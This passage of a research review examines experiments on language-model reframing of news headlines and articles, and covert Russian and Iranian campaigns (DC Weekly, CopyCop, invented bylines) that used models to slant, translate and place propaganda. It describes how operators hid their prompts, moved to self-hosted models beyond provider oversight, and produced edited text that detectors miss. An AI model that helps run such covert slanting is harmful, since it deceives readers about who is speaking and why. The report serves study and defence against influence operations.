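In the second experiment, with 176 conservatives and 172 liberals, the model could rephrase whole sentences in a calmer style closer to that of conservative writing. "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate" became "Trump's recent stance on the Civil Rights Act viewed as permitting discrimination". This time conservatives' trust rose by 0.37 points (interval 0.26 to 0.48). Judging by the spread of ratings in the pilot, that is a small effect, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Conservatives also rated the reframed headlines as less biased, by 0.34 points on a scale from 0 to 6, and as slightly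 more complete. Liberals also trusted the reframed headlines slightly more than the originals, by 0.16 points.

The two experiments had different participants and took place three months apart, so the contrast between them is not a randomised comparison. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the difference in conservatives' trust, because the confidence intervals are far apart. The reason for the gain is less clear. The original headline states as fact that Trump's action is a licence to discriminate, while the new one reports only that somebody views it that way. A conservative who rejects the accusation could sensibly trust the second headline more because it claims less. The new description also adds that the White House intends to "simplify hiring regulations".

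The reframing may have changed the content as well as the presentation. When 88 other conservatives compared the pairs, they judged that a factual claim had changed in 38 percent of cases, against 24 percent for the word swaps. Feroz and Kunst reply that their results held when they adjusted for how similar in meaning raters had found each pair. This is weak reassurance, because both versions of a headline have the same similarity score, so the score can explain little of the difference between them.

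### Tone and one-sidedness in a full article

A headline gives readers little to check its framing against. In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested a whole article, which reported that local emergency managers in the United States were no longer counting on FEMA, the federal disaster agency. Language models produced four versions, one for each combination of neutral or extreme emotional tone and balanced or one-sided coverage. The one-sided versions omitted opposing views or mentioned them only briefly. Forty-five people read each version, and another 45 read the original. The table shows the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, that readers gave before they learned that a model had been involved.

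| Version | Perceived bias | Trust | Perceived imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original article | 5.00 | 5.38 | 5.33 |
| Neutral tone, balanced | 4.80 | 5.27 | 5.27 |
| Neutral tone, one-sided | 5.02 | 5.20 | 5.42 |
| Extreme tone, balanced | 5.36 | 5.44 | 5.53 |
| Extreme tone, one-sided | 5.16 | 5.42 | 5.38 |

None of these differences between versions was statistically reliable. The one-sided and balanced versions even had the same average score for imbalance, 5.40. This experiment is too weak to show that readers fail to notice when an article leaves out the other side. It used one article on a fairly uncontentious subject, and Khatiwada and colleagues chose the sample size to detect medium effects, so the experiment could easily have missed small ones.

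Some participants also seem not to have been paying attention. The team discarded 115 of 225 sets of written answers because they were too short, incoherent, off-topic or apparently machine-written, and some of these were hotel reviews. But it kept all the numerical ratings, including those from people whose written answers it discarded. The ratings are also a little odd, since people scored the same articles well above the midpoint for both bias and trust.

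Tone did affect how people said they felt. On a 5-point scale, disgust averaged 2.62 for the original and 3.36 for both extreme versions. Anxiety rose from 2.84 to 3.53 in the version that was both extreme and one-sided. If these differences are real, a rewrite can upset readers without detectably changing how much they trust it.

*Negativity Sells?*, by Jeng, Kasangu and colleagues, found a similar separation between mood and engagement on a simulated news site. GPT-4 wrote positive or negative headlines for opinion articles from *The Washington Post* on abortion, the economy and gun control, and the site paired them with a positive image, a negative image or none. Each of the 300 participants previewed three articles. Negative versions left people more upset, hostile and afraid, while positive ones had little effect on mood. The wording of the headlines did not change engagement, a combined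 score for wanting to read on, liking, sharing and trusting the article.

Negative headlines made people more willing to pay for such a service than positive ones did. With a negative image, average willingness to pay was about 2.22 out of 5 for negative headlines and 1.62 for positive ones. Both averages are below the midpoint of 3, so most people in either group probably would not have subscribed. No group saw the original headlines, so the negative versions may have increased willingness to pay, or the positive ones may have reduced it.

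Lior, Nacchace and Stanovsky (2025), in *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, reframed 1,000 real texts in a positive or negative light and asked people what sentiment each conveyed. Positive reframing shifted these judgments more than negative reframing did. This is consistent with Jeng and colleagues' findings, since a reader can recognise that a sentence has become more cheerful without feeling happier. Neither result shows what readers think about abortion or gun control.

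### What people choose to read

The largest of these experiments on rewritten news tested whether new headlines could draw climate sceptics' attention to accurate reporting that they would normally avoid (Bago, Muller and Bonnefon, 2025, *Using Generative AI to Increase Skeptics' Engagement with Climate Science*). Llama 3 rewrote the headlines to stay true to the article without clashing with the views of somebody who denies climate change. For instance, "Inside the Giant 'Sky Rivers' Swelling with Climate Change" became "Chasing the Storm: Scientists Fly into Atmospheric Rivers to Improve Forecasts".

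About 2,000 Americans then used a mock social media feed of 20 science headlines, roughly half of them about climate. They were randomly assigned to see either the original climate headlines or the rewritten ones. They voted each headline up or down and bookmarked at least ten articles they would like to read. The 469 sceptics in the sample were 11 percentage points more likely to upvote a climate story if its headline had been rewritten. They were also 7 points more likely to bookmark it, but that difference was not statistically significant. Among people who accepted that humans are the main cause of climate change, neither difference was significant.

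Bago and colleagues had preregistered a different test, which asked whether the effect of rewriting depended on a person's prior beliefs. It did, for both upvotes and bookmarks, and on every measure of belief they tried. The headlines that worked best were the ones that had led another group of sceptics to expect to agree with the article and not regret reading it. This fits the idea that people avoid stories they expect to dislike.

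Some sceptics may have felt misled afterwards. On two of four measures of prior belief, the more sceptical participants regretted their bookmark more if they had chosen the article from a rewritten headline. Bago and colleagues suggest that these headlines led sceptics to pick more alarming articles than they otherwise would have. If so, concealing what readers would object to in a headline can attract them at first but leave them regretting their choice.

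Frames may also influence what people look for next. Poudel, Milkowski and Weninger (2025) tested this in *The Power of Framing* using real, unaltered headlines. Their 600 participants typed news queries into a mock search page, which returned three headlines. One group saw the top results. The others saw headlines selected, where possible, for a single frame, such as conflict, political strategy or human interest. Participants picked a headline to read, entered a new query, and repeated this for six rounds.

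After reading conflict or strategy headlines, people wrote queries that had less in common with the headline they had just chosen than the control group's queries did. Among people who saw conflict headlines, the share of conflict headlines in the results of their next queries also rose by 8.9 percentage points more than in the control group. The probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance was 0.015. This result is suggestive at best, because Poudel and colleagues tested several frames, and a standard correction for even five tests would require a probability below 0.01. The other frames had smaller or inconsistent effects.

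### From reading to believing

After the bookmarking task, Bago and colleagues had each participant read one of the climate articles they had bookmarked, then let them revise their answers about climate change. On three scales from 0 to 100, average belief moved towards the scientific consensus by 0.8 to 2.7 points. The shift was about the same whether people had chosen the article from an original or a rewritten headline.

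The rewritten headlines therefore attracted more approval from sceptics but did not make the article more persuasive. They could plausibly still change beliefs by getting more sceptics to read the article, but the experiment did not test that whole sequence because everybody had to read a climate article. It also lacked a group that read no climate article, so some of the small shift may come from people giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

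Effects were larger in an older experiment on outright propaganda. For *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues took six articles from covert foreign campaigns and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, write new articles making the same claims. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US-Mexico border wall. Among more than 8,000 US adults, 24.4 percent of those who had not read an article on a claim agreed with it, compared with 47.4 percent of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5 percent of those who read GPT-3's version. GPT-3's articles could be as persuasive as the originals when a person improved the instructions or discarded the weaker articles.

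The gain of 19 percentage points is far larger than the climate study found, but the two studies measured different things. Most Americans already have a view on climate change, whereas few have probably thought much about Saudi funding for a border wall. An article that asserts something unfamiliar gives readers a new reason to believe it, and these readers answered the question right after reading. Goldstein and colleagues showed that a model could already write persuasive propaganda several years ago, but they did not test whether reframing the same facts would persuade anyone. A later survey also tested whole articles, taken from the covert campaign site DCWeekly.

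One experiment seems to address the question directly. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (Hoxha and Qirici, 2026) cites work by Tohidi and colleagues that used language models to generate biased news. According to Hoxha and Qirici's summary, the way the news was presented influenced readers' perceptions even when the facts stayed the same. The summary does not give the number of readers or the size of the effect, so it supports the idea that slant alone can influence readers, but not any estimate of how much.

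The clearest evidence that framing changes opinions about policy is still Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, but it tested equivalence framing, which is rare in news. The experiments with reframed headlines did not measure whether readers changed their minds about civil rights law, gun control or a carbon tax, or whether they voted differently.

### Telling readers that a model was involved

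Lawmakers have turned to labels as one remedy for machine-written text, which can work only if labels change how people read. Khatiwada and colleagues told all readers of the rewritten versions afterwards that a language model had altered the article, showed them the original, and asked them to rate the article again. Average trust fell by about 0.26 points out of 7, a small effect of a fifth of a standard deviation. These detailed results contradict the paper's abstract, which states that disclosure modestly improved trust.

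Even the fall in ratings is uncertain. Everyone received the disclosure, so there was no comparison group to show how ratings would have changed without it. People also saw the original article at the same time, and may have been reacting to the comparison rather than to the disclosure about the model. The statistical test treated the two sets of ratings as if they came from different people, and a broader analysis of the same data found no reliable effect of disclosure.

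After seeing the label, readers were suspicious of every version. On average, they rated their agreement that somebody had clearly altered the article to push an agenda at 4.84 out of 7. On a combined measure of manipulation and ethical concern, the neutral, balanced rewrite scored highest, at 4.98, and the neutral, one-sided rewrite scored lowest, at 4.49. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the label helped readers tell a slanted rewrite from a fair one. A general warning may make them distrust both.

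Earlier studies cited by Khatiwada and colleagues had mixed results. Parshakov and colleagues found that people preferred machine-written text until they learned its source, while Rossner and colleagues found that disclosure made no difference to the credibility of sports reports. Zhang and Gosline found that people raised their opinion of a text when they learned that a human had written it, but did not mark down text from a machine. The effect probably depends on the subject and the label's wording. "A model corrected the spelling" and "a model removed the opposing view" should not have the same effect on trust, but the label "AI-modified" covers both.

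### When greater trust is the problem

Feroz and Kunst, like Bago and colleagues, wanted to help readers consider accurate information from sources they would otherwise dismiss. The same technique could help a propagandist. Readers often treat partisan language as a warning and discount what follows, so a rewrite that removes this language also removes a reason for doubt, whether or not the text deserves to be believed. Feroz and Kunst did not select their headlines for accuracy, and they warn that the method would also make people more receptive to false or misleading content. They recommend using it only on material someone has already checked.

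Fact-checking would not be enough for true but slanted news. Feroz and Kunst measured how biased conservatives thought the rewritten headlines were, although the word "debiasing" suggests that the headlines had less slant. The civil rights example became more acceptable to conservatives partly because it included the White House's account of its own aims. The new version may be fairer than the original or may just lean the other way, and a drop in perceived bias among one political group cannot show which is true.

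Reframing had the largest effect on readers who trusted the media least. It raised trust by 0.36 points among people well below average in media trust, and by 0.17 points among people well above it. This could help bring distrustful readers back to reliable reporting, but it could also help a covert campaign get them to accept its version of events. Liberals did not object to the new headlines, which helps with either aim, because a rewrite that wins over opponents without annoying supporters is unlikely to draw complaints from either group.

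These studies used more human checking than a propagandist would need. Bago and colleagues had a professional fact-checker review 47 rewritten headlines, and dropped 19 that did not represent the article accurately enough. Without that review, the method would have misled many more readers about what the articles said. Still, the dual-use argument is so far an inference from well-meant experiments. Trust rose slightly for ten headlines from a known type of outlet, and showing the same gain for covert propaganda would take a separate experiment.

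### How far the results extend beyond the experiments

Most participants read a text once and answered questions immediately, so the studies could understate or overstate the effects in ordinary life. Real campaigns can repeat a message for months, which could make their effects larger. But Bago and colleagues note that the effects of one-off attempts to change people's views tend to decay quickly, and Poudel and colleagues found that a headline's influence on later queries declined with each round.

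In the search experiment, people who saw the same frame round after round did not move steadily closer to it. The session took only a few minutes, though, so the result is weak evidence about how someone would respond to seeing the same frame every morning for a year.

Competing frames are a more serious problem for a would-be persuader. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave people either one frame or a mix of opposing ones, on issues such as a plan to limit urban growth. Some frames used arguments that other people had judged strong, and some used arguments judged weak. A strong frame on its own shifted opinion, but two equally strong frames on opposite sides largely cancelled out. Repeating a weak argument did not make it beat a strong one. Experiments that show readers a single frame may therefore exaggerate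 its effect in an open debate.

Competing frames protect readers only if readers see them. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found that when opposing messages arrived at different times, many people gave most weight to the latest one. A campaign that publishes in large quantities might supply the last message a reader sees, or the only one on an obscure local issue. Competing frames are a good reason to doubt that reframed news can easily change opinion on a famous controversy, but a weaker reason to doubt it for a council vote that two small websites cover.

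The studies also differ from ordinary life because participants had to rate headlines that they might have scrolled past at home, and in the climate study they had to read an article to the end. This exaggerates how much text reaches people, but it is less of a problem for headlines, which are often all that people see. Feroz and Kunst cite estimates that 59 percent of links shared on Twitter were never clicked, and that people forwarded about 75 percent of news links on Facebook without opening them first.

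Small effects are especially hard to detect with small samples. Bago and colleagues calculated that they would have needed about 1,000 sceptics and 350 headlines to detect their bookmark effect reliably. They had fewer than half that many sceptics and only 28 headlines. The number of texts matters as much as the number of people, because a claim about reframed news in general has to hold for articles that nobody tested. Feroz and Kunst used ten headlines from one outlet on one day, and Khatiwada and colleagues used a single article. More participants would make the results for those texts more precise, but would not show whether they hold for other texts.

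Because of these weaknesses, the true effects could be larger or smaller than those measured. Finding no effect on trust among 45 readers does not prove that slant is harmless, and a rise of a third of a point does not prove that it changes votes.

### Why simulated readers are not enough

Testing hundreds of texts on thousands of people is expensive, so some researchers use language models in place of readers. They give a model a description of a person, such as a conservative man of 40 with little trust in the media, and ask it to answer as that person would. To test this method, Feroz and Kunst created a simulated counterpart for almost every human participant, with the same age, gender, race and attitudes, and gave it the same headlines.

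The word swaps had no detectable effect on people, but the simulated conservatives reported clear improvements. Their trust rose by 0.27 points and their perception of bias fell by 0.44. The main simulations used o3-mini, which had also written the headlines, but five other OpenAI models made the same mistake on all four measures.

The simulations did better with the reframed headlines, which had a real effect to predict. The table compares the changes among conservatives. The human figures come from an analysis that combined people and simulations, so they differ slightly from those given earlier.

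| Measure | Change among people | Change among simulated readers |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived bias (0 to 6) | −0.38 | −0.96 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | +0.41 | +0.50 |
| Completeness (1 to 7) | +0.19 | +0.48 |
| Openness to the view (1 to 7) | +0.32 | +0.53 |

The simulations got the direction of the effect right in every row, and their estimate for trust was fairly close, but their estimates for perceived bias and completeness were more than twice the actual effects. Newer models were not more accurate, and GPT-5, the most recent of the six, produced the largest overestimates on three of the four measures.

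The models were also wrong about which readers would respond to reframing. All six predicted a larger effect on readers who identified strongly with their political group, but this was not true of real readers. Three also wrongly predicted that liberals would react badly. A newsroom that relied on these simulations might abandon a harmless change or aim it at the wrong audience.

One likely reason is that the simulated responses depended too much on wording and too little on what a person already knew. In the first experiment, people trusted a headline far more if they had recently seen its topic in the news. A one standard deviation increase in familiarity was associated with 0.87 more points of trust among people but only 0.03 among simulated readers, even though the model's instructions included each person's familiarity rating. The simulated readers also received all ten headlines at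 once, while people saw them one at a time, which may have made differences in wording stand out to the model.

Adding more simulated readers does not help, because the error is systematic and a larger sample only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number. In the word-swap experiment, the interval for simulated trust ran from 0.23 to 0.32, which looks far more precise than the human result but excludes the human estimate of 0.05.

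Simulated readers respond somewhat like people. Lior and colleagues tested eleven models and found that each one's reactions to reframed sentences correlated with human reactions at 0.52 or higher, though GPT models matched people least well. Feroz and Kunst also cite a project by Cui, Li and Zhou that repeated 156 psychology experiments with language models and reproduced 73 to 81 percent of the main effects, though usually at an exaggerated size. Simulations may be good enough for choosing which rewrites to test on people first, but not for deciding whether a rewrite works, since all six models in the word-swap experiment showed an effect that human readers did not.

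## How covert campaigns have used rewritten news

Covert campaigns have used language models to rewrite news since at least September 2023, when the Russian operators of a fake American news site stopped copying articles and began reframing them. Researchers have been able to study that site and its successors closely, partly because the operators kept accidentally publishing fragments of their instructions to the model. Researchers have good evidence about how these campaigns work and how much they publish, but much less about who reads them.

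### What makes the use covert

A covert campaign hides who is behind it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) uses a wider definition that also includes campaigns that hide their purpose. When such a campaign uses rewritten news, its organisers choose a slant, apply it to many articles, and hide the articles' authorship and purpose from readers.

Openly partisan outlets, such as the Russian state broadcaster RT, also apply a slant consistently, but under their own names. DC Weekly, a fake American site, used to republish RT's articles almost word for word as its own, so the deception was entirely about where the articles came from.

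Content farms, which publish cheap and often machine-written articles in bulk to earn advertising money, are hard to tell apart from covert campaigns. Like covert campaigns, they may invent reporters and copy other people's work, but they follow whatever subject brings in visitors and have no reason to favour the same side every time. A profit motive doesn't rule out a covert campaign, because some contractors run them for paying clients. The more useful test is whether the slant serves a hidden sponsor, which readers can rarely tell from one article.

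### DC Weekly before and after

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studies DC Weekly's adoption of a language model. The site claimed to be American, and its journalists were fictional. In December 2023, the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it as part of a Russian operation that used it to spread more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. One story falsely claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. It spread through tens of thousands of social media posts, and members of the US Congress repeated it. The wider operation, which Microsoft tracks as Storm-1516, stages such stories and plants them on obscure websites.

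A news site that published only invented scandals would look suspicious, so DC Weekly regularly published real news alongside them. Until September 2023 it copied most of this news from RT and The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site, and replaced the original outlet's name with its own. The copying stopped on 20 September. Searches for phrases from the new articles found no matches elsewhere, but the articles had the same facts, quotations and pictures as stories published that day by other outlets, mainly Fox News and Russian state media. One article from the first day carried a notice that GPT-3 had generated it, along with a disclaimer about the views of Fox News.

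Before the exposure became public, the Clemson team downloaded almost everything DC Weekly had published. Wack and colleagues analysed the 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, an average of about 94 a day. The site published 2.4 times as many articles a day after the switch as before. This comparison uses a cautious baseline. Output had fallen sharply in the two months before the switch, so they mainly used the busier period before that.

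Rewriting an article is hardly faster than copying it, so it probably increased DC Weekly's output by giving the site more articles to work with. A site that copies word for word can only use articles that already have the slant it wants, and few outlets publish them. Because a model could add the slant, DC Weekly could also use mainstream American reports and translated Russian ones. Leaked fragments show that a model also scored articles for importance, which presumably helped the operators decide what to run.

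The articles' topics also changed. Wack and colleagues used an entailment model to score, from 0 to 1, how well statements such as "The text mentions guns" matched articles from June and October 2023.

| Subject | Average score, June 2023 | Average score, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| International news | 0.70 | 0.83 |

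The scores measure the program's confidence, so 0.69 doesn't mean that 69 percent of the articles mentioned guns. The Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October could also explain some of these changes, so Wack and colleagues adjusted for how much each article discussed Israel and Ukraine. They still found a large rise in coverage of guns and crime.

They also report that the site's coverage became more diverse, but their evidence for this is weaker than it looks. They used a topic model, a program that sorts words into groups that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each article belongs to each group. For each article they then calculated the entropy,

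H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. An article about a single topic scores 0, and the score rises as an article divides more evenly among several topics. The average went from 0.29 to 0.45. Wack and colleagues call this almost double, though it is an increase of about 55 percent. More importantly, an average of this kind describes how mixed the typical article is. A site that ran 28 articles on 28 different topics would score 0 if each article stuck to its own subject. The wider range of sources is more direct evidence that DC Weekly broadened its coverage.

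A before-and-after comparison can show that the site changed, and the abrupt change in its text, together with the leaked notice, is convincing evidence of when it began using the model. But the comparison can't show that the model caused all the other changes, because there was no similar site without AI to compare it with. The operators might have hired staff, received more money or decided to expand at the same time, and Wack and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such explanations. They also say the shift in subjects may have been an accident of the new method rather than something the operators wanted.

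### The survey of 880 Americans

Wack and colleagues tested whether readers found DC Weekly's articles less convincing after the switch, which would have made the larger output less useful to a propagandist. They randomly selected ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. They showed these to a sample of American adults balanced by age, gender and political affiliation, and analysed the answers of 880 people. Participants rated their agreement with the article's main claim and the credibility of the website, each from 1 to 5.

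Articles from both periods substantially increased agreement over the baseline. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site about equally credible in both periods, with a difference of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they were no less willing to share the newer articles.

The result suggests that a propagandist could publish more than twice as much without an obvious loss of quality. But it doesn't isolate the effect of reframing, because the two sets of articles came from different sources and reported different events. Nobody compared a news report with a slanted version of the same report. The older articles were also a demanding standard, since professional partisans and state journalists had written most of them. The model's articles matched RT's for persuasiveness, but that doesn't show whether the model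 made the Fox News reports it started from any more persuasive.

### CopyCop

DC Weekly was soon one of many such sites. *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) describes a network of twelve websites, such as *The Boston Times* and *Miami Chronicle*, that posed as local or national news outlets in the United States, Britain and France. Recorded Future, the American company that published the report and sells intelligence about online threats, named the network CopyCop and judged that it was likely run from Russia and aligned with the Russian government. The sites shared security certificates, page designs and invented staff, and at least one was on a server in Russia.

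The network had close technical ties to DC Weekly and its reported owner, John Mark Dougan, an American who fled to Russia in 2016. Dougan has said he owns several of the sites but denies that they belong to a Russian influence operation.

CopyCop took articles from Fox News, Al Jazeera, the French outlets La Croix and TV5Monde, and Russian publications. A model translated them where necessary and changed their slant. The operators often kept the original pictures, and some image files still had Russian names that matched headlines on the news site Gazeta.ru.

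The *Miami Chronicle*, which looked like a local Florida newspaper, ran an article whose headline attributed to *The National Interest*, an American magazine, the claim that NATO's outdated weapons were failing Ukraine. The Russian newspaper Gazeta.ru had picked out the magazine's opinion and reported it in Russian. CopyCop's model then translated a summary into English, in what a note at the end of the article called a conservative tone. A fact-checker who looked up the magazine might well have found that it had published something similar.

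Some of the leaked instructions told the model which political position to take on a government's policies and whose interests to defend. Others set a general attitude towards institutions such as NATO and large companies, or listed politicians and countries to present favourably or unfavourably. More than 90 articles on a single site contained the same leaked instruction, and all of them came from the two French outlets. Recorded Future infers that the operators tailored separate instructions to each source's language and audience. This is strong evidence that the slant was chosen centrally, which is normally the hardest part of a covert campaign to prove.

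By March 2024 the network had published more than 19,000 articles, not counting those on DC Weekly. Most of the sites followed similar daily patterns and published a new article about once an hour, so much of the process was probably automated. Automation would also explain why nobody removed the leaked instructions.

Investigators can't rely on these leaks for long. The leaks appear only in articles that nobody checked, and operators can learn to filter them out. In a follow-up report in September 2025, Recorded Future found that CopyCop had switched from OpenAI's models to modified versions of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, which it ran on its own servers. When a campaign runs its own model, no company can close its account or read its instructions, so outside investigators have only the published articles to work from.

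### Invented journalists in real newspapers

The operators of the Iranian campaign that OpenAI disclosed on 8 October 2026 reached readers by persuading existing newspapers to publish their articles, rather than creating their own. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* named the campaign "Bogus Bylines" and treated planting articles and mass-posting comments as separate activities. OpenAI counted almost 100 articles under seven invented bylines, published between July 2025 and October 2026, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times. The articles appeared more often after war broke out between the United States and Iran.

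According to Mina's *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (2026), the operators gave ChatGPT drafts in English and asked it to check them against a particular outlet's submission rules. They also had it write emails to editors and a biography for one of the invented journalists. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) adds that the operators typed their instructions in Persian and used VPNs to hide their location. Several of the invented journalists had social media accounts, so an editor who looked one up would have found a plausible career.

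The most prolific columnist, "Ervin B. Hoskins", claimed to be an American freelance writer. The columns cast the United States as the clear aggressor, Israel as an unreliable ally, and Iran as a defiant country facing a much stronger enemy, according to a Radio Svoboda report that Sizov (2026) relayed for Ukrainian readers in *Іран використовує ШІ для дискредитації США*. People who sincerely hold these views could have written the same columns. Mina points out that the arguments were not necessarily false, but that readers were misled about who was making them.

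One Hoskins column reached the *Port St. Joe Star*, a small weekly in Florida, through PeaceVoice, a service that had supplied the paper with articles for years. The publisher, David Adlerstein, thought the column suited his readers and trusted the service, so he did not check the author's identity. PeaceVoice said it had not known about the deception, and tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions. Daily Kos, a liberal American site that had also carried Hoskins's work, said the articles were on its community pages, where members can post without prior editing.

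These editors had not received earlier warnings. Meta removed Hoskins's Instagram account in August 2026, but the *Star* published the column in September. Another of the bylines, "Michael Harrison", had appeared in March, when Meta acted against an Iranian campaign.

Reports of the case differ on basic points. AFP quotes OpenAI as saying the articles appeared in roughly a dozen outlets, whereas Sizov (2026), in *Іранські фейки, що створені ШІ, ативно публікуються в американських інтернет-виданнях*, gives at least 20. The Radio Svoboda report attributes the operation to Iran's intelligence services, but OpenAI thought a commercial firm had probably run it for hire. Some accounts describe the articles as generated by AI, although the operators at least sometimes supplied drafts for the model to revise. A tool designed to detect machine-written text may miss an article that a model has only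 edited.

The case also involves reframing less directly than CopyCop does. The articles were mostly opinion columns, and the published accounts don't show that they were rewritten from someone else's news reports. Still, the accounts show that a slanted article can get past a real editor if its supposed author looks genuine.

Campaigns from outside Iran have also used this method and placed articles in real outlets. Russian military intelligence placed articles in Western publications under the name "Alice Donovan" in 2016 and 2017, without a language model. OpenAI's *Operation "Sponsored Discontent"* (2025) describes a likely Chinese campaign whose AI-written Spanish articles appeared on Latin American news sites. A language model mainly makes it easier to write fluently in a foreign language and adapt the same material to each editor.

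### Scale, cost and influence

Publishing many articles does not necessarily mean reaching many readers. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that in the 2016 US election campaign, Russia's Internet Research Agency employed 400 people and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height. DC Weekly averaged about 660 articles a week on a single website. The two counts aren't equivalent because many of the agency's items were tweets or comments. The agency's posts reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, and nothing suggests that DC Weekly's routine articles reached anywhere near that many people.

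The saving in labour is probably real, though nobody has measured it well. Wack and colleagues had no information about the site's costs. C. Shawn Eib, an investigator at the firm Alethea, said in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer influence campaigns as a service. This is the informed opinion of someone who investigates such firms, but it doesn't include an estimate of how much they save. Cheaper writing also doesn't reduce the cost of finding an audience. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, said in KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel* that distribution was the main challenge and that AI did not solve it.

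Nimmo also devised the Breakout Scale, which OpenAI uses to rate how far a campaign has spread. It runs from 1, for activity that stays within one community on one platform, to 6, for a campaign that prompts a change in policy or a call for violence. Most of the campaigns OpenAI has described in this way are near the bottom:

- In August 2024, OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* placed an earlier Iranian campaign at the low end of Category 2. It had published AI-written articles on five fake news sites, some posing as progressive and some as conservative, and OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared them on social media.
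- A Chinese campaign against American data centres, which drew largely on legitimate reporting, was in Category 1. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* summed up its achievement as "basically nothing".
- A Russian campaign that promoted a fake think tank reached the lower end of Category 3, although most of its posts had few views, as Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, reports.

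Governments have also struggled to attract an audience without AI-written articles. A researcher who helped expose a covert American campaign wrote in Lawfare that its front media outlets and fake accounts had attracted almost no engagement. *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (NBC News, 2025) describes a study by the analytics company Graphika, which found that all nine influence operations it examined had adopted generative AI and often used it badly.

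Recorded Future reported in 2024 that the CopyCop network had begun to attract significant engagement. It gave the example of a false story on a site called the *London Crier*, which claimed that Zelensky had bought a former home of King Charles for £20 million. One social media post about the story had more than 250,000 views within a day.

These two descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because Recorded Future attributed the engagement to a small number of targeted articles that people had written, not to the thousands of rewritten ones. Established Russian networks and prominent accounts then spread those articles. The yacht story spread in a similar way. In both cases, an outright fabrication that cast a famous person as the villain spread, but the reframed news around it apparently did not.

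The reframed news could still have made the yacht story more believable, because a visitor who followed a link to it would have found a busy news site with thousands of ordinary articles. Nobody has tested this by showing readers the same fabrication on a full site and on an empty one. It is a reasonable guess, though, and probably the best explanation of why the operators produced those articles.

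The Iranian articles avoided part of the distribution problem by appearing in outlets that already had readers. Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor together have more than 3 million followers on Facebook, according to Sizov's account of the bylines. That figure is a rough upper limit on the audience the articles might have reached through those pages, but it doesn't show how many people read a particular column. The Record reported in October 2026, in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, that the same operation's AI-written comments on social media seem to have drawn little attention.

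Another operation that OpenAI disclosed on the same day supports the same conclusion. Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America. Its local employees produced most of its original material, apparently without knowing whom they were working for. According to The Record, some of the centre's claims spread far enough to draw official denials. Its advantage over a site like DC Weekly was real staff with local knowledge.

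The low ratings deserve some caution. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products did little harm, just as a company that sells threat intelligence has an interest in finding threats. OpenAI's first report on the subject, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), stated that the company's services had not gained the campaigns a significant audience, which is a narrower claim than saying they had no audience. Views and shares also don't measure changes of opinion. And investigators can rate only the campaigns they find, so they may have missed a careful one that runs its own model and plants a few articles in respected outlets.

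Some of these sites may be aimed at chatbots more than at people. A site with hardly any human visitors could still influence the answers of a chatbot that searches the web or learns from it. *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network in 33 percent of tests. That network has also amplified CopyCop's stories. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, asked three chatbots about 180 questions on international conflicts and found state-aligned sources in 57 percent of the answers (FDD, 2026). It counted Al Jazeera as state-aligned, which makes the figure hard to compare with the first. Neither result shows that the operators intended to influence chatbots, or that a chatbot would pick up a slant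 from accurate but reframed news as readily as it repeats a false claim.

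## Detecting machine authorship in a sentence

Authorship detectors need only the published text, so investigators can use them even when a covert campaign runs its own language model. They can work well on long passages that a model wrote from scratch, but they do much worse on a reframed news sentence, which is short and may consist mostly of a reporter's own words. It is also unclear whether such a sentence counts as machine-written.

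### When six words change

Suppose a model replaces "on Tuesday" in the neutral sentence about the bus fare with six new words, producing "The city council voted four months before the local elections to raise the single bus fare from $2.00 to $2.20." The frame is now political, but the reporter wrote 14 of the 20 words.

Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, compare three published definitions of what detectors are supposed to find, and each leads to a different result for this sentence. Crothers and colleagues (2023) include any text that a machine has "produced, modified, or extended", which covers all 20 words. Kumarage and colleagues (2024) count whatever a language model outputs, which is 20 words if the model retyped the whole sentence and six if it only suggested a replacement phrase. In their survey, Junchao Wu and colleagues (2025) require "cohesive,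 grammatically sound, and pertinent content", and it is unclear whether a six-word fragment qualifies.

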